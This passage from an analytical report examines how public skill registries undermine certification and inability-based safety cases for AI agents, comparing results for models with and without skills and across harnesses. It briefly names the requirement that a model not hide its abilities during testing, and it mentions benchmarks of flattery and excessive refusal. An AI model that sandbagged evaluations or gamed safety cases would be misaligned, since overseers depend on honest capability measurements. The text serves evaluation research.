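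Treating small edits as harmless would not solve this. In Common Criteria, corrections to grammar or formatting in a product's documents are typical minor changes, since they don't alter how the product works. But a model acts on a skill's instructions, so rewording them can alter what the agent does, as it did in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Under the EUCC definition, almost any edit to a skill would count as major because it "may" affect the result.

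### Changes that nobody files

Both older systems rely on an owner who makes the changes, or at least knows about them, and who can lose the approval. A Common Criteria developer writes the impact analysis report, and a device manufacturer is responsible for each update under its plan. Someone who publishes a skill holds no certificate and may never have heard of the agents that load it, so nobody can submit a report on the skill when it appears.

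A developer could take on that role by running its own store, testing each skill and accepting responsibility for the ones it lists. This would restore the conditions that make certification work, but users would lose the open registry that made the agent attractive. Those who wanted an unlisted skill would have a reason to turn off the restriction, just as many Windows 2000 users had a reason to connect to outside networks.

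Re-assessment fits an agent that stays open to public registries better than maintenance does, because the product hasn't changed but the means of attacking or misusing it have. Under CCDB's rules, the holder can request re-assessment at any time or have it done at regular intervals. For an open agent, regular re-assessment would have to be compulsory, since no single event triggers it, and the intervals would have to be much shorter than the two years common for maintenance.

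The European Commission also specifies that if a product fails re-assessment, the certification body should withdraw its certificate and can issue a new one with a different scope. For an agent, that could mean losing approval for use with registry search but keeping it for the version with a fixed list of skills. The developer would then have to turn search off for existing users, which is practical only if it runs the agent on its own servers.

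## Do results for the model alone still mean anything?

Testing an agent without skills takes much less work than any of the methods described so far. The evaluator has no registry to search, and newly uploaded skills don't make the result out of date. Most agent benchmarks work this way, and a developer that can't keep re-assessing its agent may be tempted to rely on them. How far it can rely on them depends on how well an agent's score without skills predicts its score with skills.

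Nobody can test a model entirely alone on a task that involves taking actions, because some program has to carry them out. A *model-only result* here means the model's score in a general-purpose harness with no skills installed.

### Three views

Some researchers think testing models is the wrong way to assess safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which looks like any other work email. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model writing the email never sees, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

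The essay is mainly about misuse, and this example is more about whether a model can recognize a harmful request than about what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on testing applies more directly to capability. They think testers should find out how far attackers could get with the best models, which may mean building stronger attack pipelines, and stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. A developer has little reason to do this well, because success would force it to admit that it is releasing a model that people can use for attacks. For the same reason, it has little incentive to search a registry well for dangerous skills.

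In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

A second group treats model-only results as lower bounds that are still useful for prediction. METR publishes *time horizons*, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), METR regards them as reasonable lower bounds. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) describes safety evaluations in general as lower bounds too, because testers can't always elicit everything a model can do.

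A lower bound can still inform a decision if the evaluator adds a forecast. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aggressively extrapolated the trend in time horizons over the next six months. It concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it studied, though it couldn't rule out a sharp break in the trend. METR also used the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about elicitation.

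The third view is that a low score means something only if the testers equipped the model as well as an attacker would. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds this condition into its argument for releasing a model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied how much harnesses matter, advise anyone measuring an AI system's maximum capability to run the model in several harnesses and take the best score.

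### The order changes less than the scores

SkillsBench offers a way to check these views, because Li and colleagues ran the same 18 configurations with and without curated skills. Ranking the configurations under each condition gives two lists. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the lists agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order):

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks and n is the number of configurations. The squared differences add up to 178, so ρ = 1 − 1,068 / 5,814 = 0.82.

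That correlation is fairly high, but much of the agreement comes from the top and bottom of the ranking. The two GPT-5.5 configurations, OpenHands and Codex, take the top two places both with and without skills, and MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite take the bottom two. Among the other 14 configurations, ρ is only 0.61. GLM 5.1 rises from 11th place to 5th with skills, and Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from 6th to 12th. Of the 153 pairs of configurations, 25 swap order.

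Noise explains some of this. Without skills, the configurations in 8th to 11th place scored within 1.1 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points if the runs were independent. An evaluator with only those scores would reasonably have called the four equally capable, but with skills they scored between 47.2% and 58.4%.

The scores themselves change far more than the order. The table shows how many of the 18 configurations reach various cut-offs.

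| Cut-off | Without skills | With curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 11 | 17 |
| 40% | 6 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 11 |
| 60% | 0 | 4 |

If skills added 16.6 points to every configuration's score, the ranking wouldn't change, but every configuration would be 16.6 points closer to the threshold or further past it. The ranking can change only if the gains differ. On SkillsBench, the standard deviation is about 6 points for the gains and about 10 for the scores without skills, so a configuration that starts well ahead usually stays ahead.

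A model-only score is a poor predictor of how much skills will add. Across the 18 configurations, the correlation between the score without skills and the gain from skills is −0.03, or −0.33 if Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest score and the smallest gain, is left out. With a cut-off of 50%, adding the average gain to each model-only score would wrongly clear GLM 5.1, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 58.4%, 53.0% and 50.1% with skills. A more complex formula based on the same scores wouldn't help much.

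Adding the largest gain, 25.7 points, to the score without skills is safer. Only three configurations would then stay below 50%, and all three did so with curated skills, but this margin also gives four false alarms. The evaluator also knows the largest gain only after running every configuration with skills, and other skills might have added more.

### Changing only the harness

Scores can move just as far when nobody installs a skill. The clearest recent case is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*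 gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. At low reasoning effort, the gap was more than 80 points. Reasoning effort appears to matter a great deal in the Standard harness, but it barely matters in the Provider Adapter, so a conclusion about the model's reasoning would also depend on the harness.

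Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra leads either way, but comparing scores from different harnesses overstates its lead by 37 points. Sol's score also depended on the setup. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels of one game after the company retained the model's reasoning and enabled a setting that condenses long conversations. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past that game's first level. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed the same kind of effect.

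Starace ran a more controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. He gave five models the same 139 questions, three times each, in three harnesses:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between planning and acting
- a design with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing
- a design that writes a complete plan before using any tools

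Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions differed by 28 points between its best and worst harnesses. That gap excludes runs affected by a software bug and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct was Opus's best harness on the easier questions and its worst on the harder ones. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points across harnesses.

Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness, but the results contradicted this. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the dependence will shrink as models improve. Part of the gap may come from tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool.

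Other comparisons found almost no difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's own general-purpose harnesses. When METR resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's score was still climbing when its token budget ran out, so METR quadrupled the budget, which barely changed the result.

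METR suggests that its own harnesses held up against Claude Code and Codex because companies build those products mainly for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. The large gaps on ARC-AGI-3 probably arise instead because the Standard harness discards the model's reasoning between requests. A better harness helps less when the model already has everything essential.

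This would also explain why harness gaps without skills are a poor guide to harness gaps with them, since how well a harness finds and presents skills matters only when skills are available. On SkillsBench, Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but not with them. Adding skills widened Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap between Gemini CLI and OpenHands from 2 points to 8, and narrowed GPT-5.5's gap between OpenHands and Codex from 5 points to 1.

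Researchers disagree about whether model rankings hold across harnesses. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which rankings stayed stable while predictions of absolute scores got worse. Gundlach and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs 18 models in more than one harness per benchmark. They found that rankings changed substantially on most benchmarks, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. After they controlled for cost and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. Most of their comparisons were between a harness built for one benchmark and the same general harness, so the effect may be smaller between two general harnesses.

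### Measured safety

By contrast, some harnesses barely change how willing models are to behave badly in tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, through a direct connection and in each of three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But that harness also dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that changing the question format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points.

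The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This small share doesn't establish that model-only testing is enough, because averages can hide effects that cancel out. On questions that test for flattery, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each configuration. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, so they don't show how much a harness or a skill would help with a dangerous task.

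### The step that fails in an inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for one that rests on a model's inability to help with cyberattacks. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. The developer claims that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits the claim into conventional attacks, which it can list and test for, and novel attacks, which it monitors for after release.
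2. It breaks conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.
3. For each risk model, it chooses stand-in tasks and sets a threshold. In the example, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, and the threshold marks the level of a professional with one to three years' experience.
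4. It tests the system and shows that the score stays below the threshold.
5. It argues that the testers elicited enough. They must have worked hard enough to match the attacker, and the model must not have been hiding its abilities.

Public skills mainly undermine the fifth step. Goemans and colleagues let the required elicitation effort depend on the attacker, so limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated one. This assumes that attackers have to improve the agent themselves, but public skills make that unnecessary. The template gives its technical non-expert up to $1,000 and several weeks, so this attacker could also afford the skill search described earlier, which would cost about $860.

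For more capable attackers, the template calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which continues until the gains level off and no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. A developer that leaves out skills would struggle to meet this standard, as it would the European code's.

Skills also weaken the second step. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that a system masters easier attacks before harder ones, but skills don't add ability in that order. On SkillsBench, curated skills let agents pass one task they had almost always failed, and lowered the score on some others. If someone publishes a good skill for an advanced technique, an agent might carry out that technique while still failing at simpler attacks that nobody has written a skill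 for.

Installable skills affect the rest of the template less. The stand-in tasks don't depend on what the agent has installed, and neither do the thresholds, which come from tests of people or expert estimates.

### Can a registry, a date and a budget repair it?

A developer could replace the open-ended claim with a narrower one. For example, it might claim that on July 14, its testers searched a named snapshot of public skills with a stated method and a $1,000 budget, and found no set that raised the agent's score above 45% on the test tasks. Another evaluator with the same snapshot could check that.

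Stating the conditions is normal in older safety work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI developers use safety cases, cites a standard definition in which the case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". But the stated environment has to match the real one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting for a frontier system as widespread deployment, with many users interacting with it in open-ended ways. A safety case that assumes a frozen registry describes a different setting unless the harness refuses to load any skill outside it.

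The narrower claim is therefore sound evidence about that snapshot, but the developer has to argue separately that a better search, unlisted skills or later uploads wouldn't push the score past the threshold.

The template gives partial answers. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, in effect adding a margin, to allow for improvements that people keep to themselves. They also suggest that evaluators watch leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new enhancements. However, the duty to revise the safety case appears in the part about novel attacks. A new skill that makes a familiar attack easier belongs in the part about conventional attacks, where monitoring is only meant to keep the testers' methods up to date. A developer could fix this by treating a higher score on a fresh snapshot as a reason to revise the whole case.

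That fix works only if the developer can act on what it learns. The template includes an emergency plan for taking the system offline, which is no use once the weights are public. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to use it.

The repaired argument also no longer rests on inability alone. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments, in which existing safeguards prevent the harm. A case that depends on monitoring the registry after release, retesting the agent and possibly switching it off is partly a control argument, so the developer should have to show that those safeguards work.

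### Decisions that model-only results can support

A model-only result is enough to show that an agent needs safeguards if the score is above the threshold. Users can always run the agent without skills, so testing with skills could only show that the problem is worse.

A model-only result below the threshold can still help evaluators decide what to test next, provided the shortlist is long. On SkillsBench, an evaluator would have had to shortlist the top 11 configurations in the model-only ranking to include the five that scored highest with skills. Model-only results can also show a trend if the tasks and harness stay the same from one model to the next. METR's six-month extrapolation uses results this way. Evaluators can use such a trend to anticipate steady progress, but not to rule out a jump caused by a single new skill.

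Model-only results may also be enough for an agent that can't load outside skills, such as a booking assistant with a fixed set of tools on the company's own servers. The tests should use those tools, and the company has to control what instructions and code users can bring in.

Results for the model alone can't support an inability argument for an agent that users can extend. They also can't show that a new model is no riskier than an older one, since one pair in six swapped order on SkillsBench.

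Releasing a model's weights is the decision where a mistake is hardest to undo. Bowen and colleagues consider a model likely to be safe for open release if tests find no dangerous capabilities before the developer adds safeguards, and the finished model consistently refuses harmful requests. Their definition of a model can include the scaffolding around it, so testers could run these tests with skills installed. If they test without skills, a finding of no dangerous capabilities covers only what the model could do before anyone extended it.
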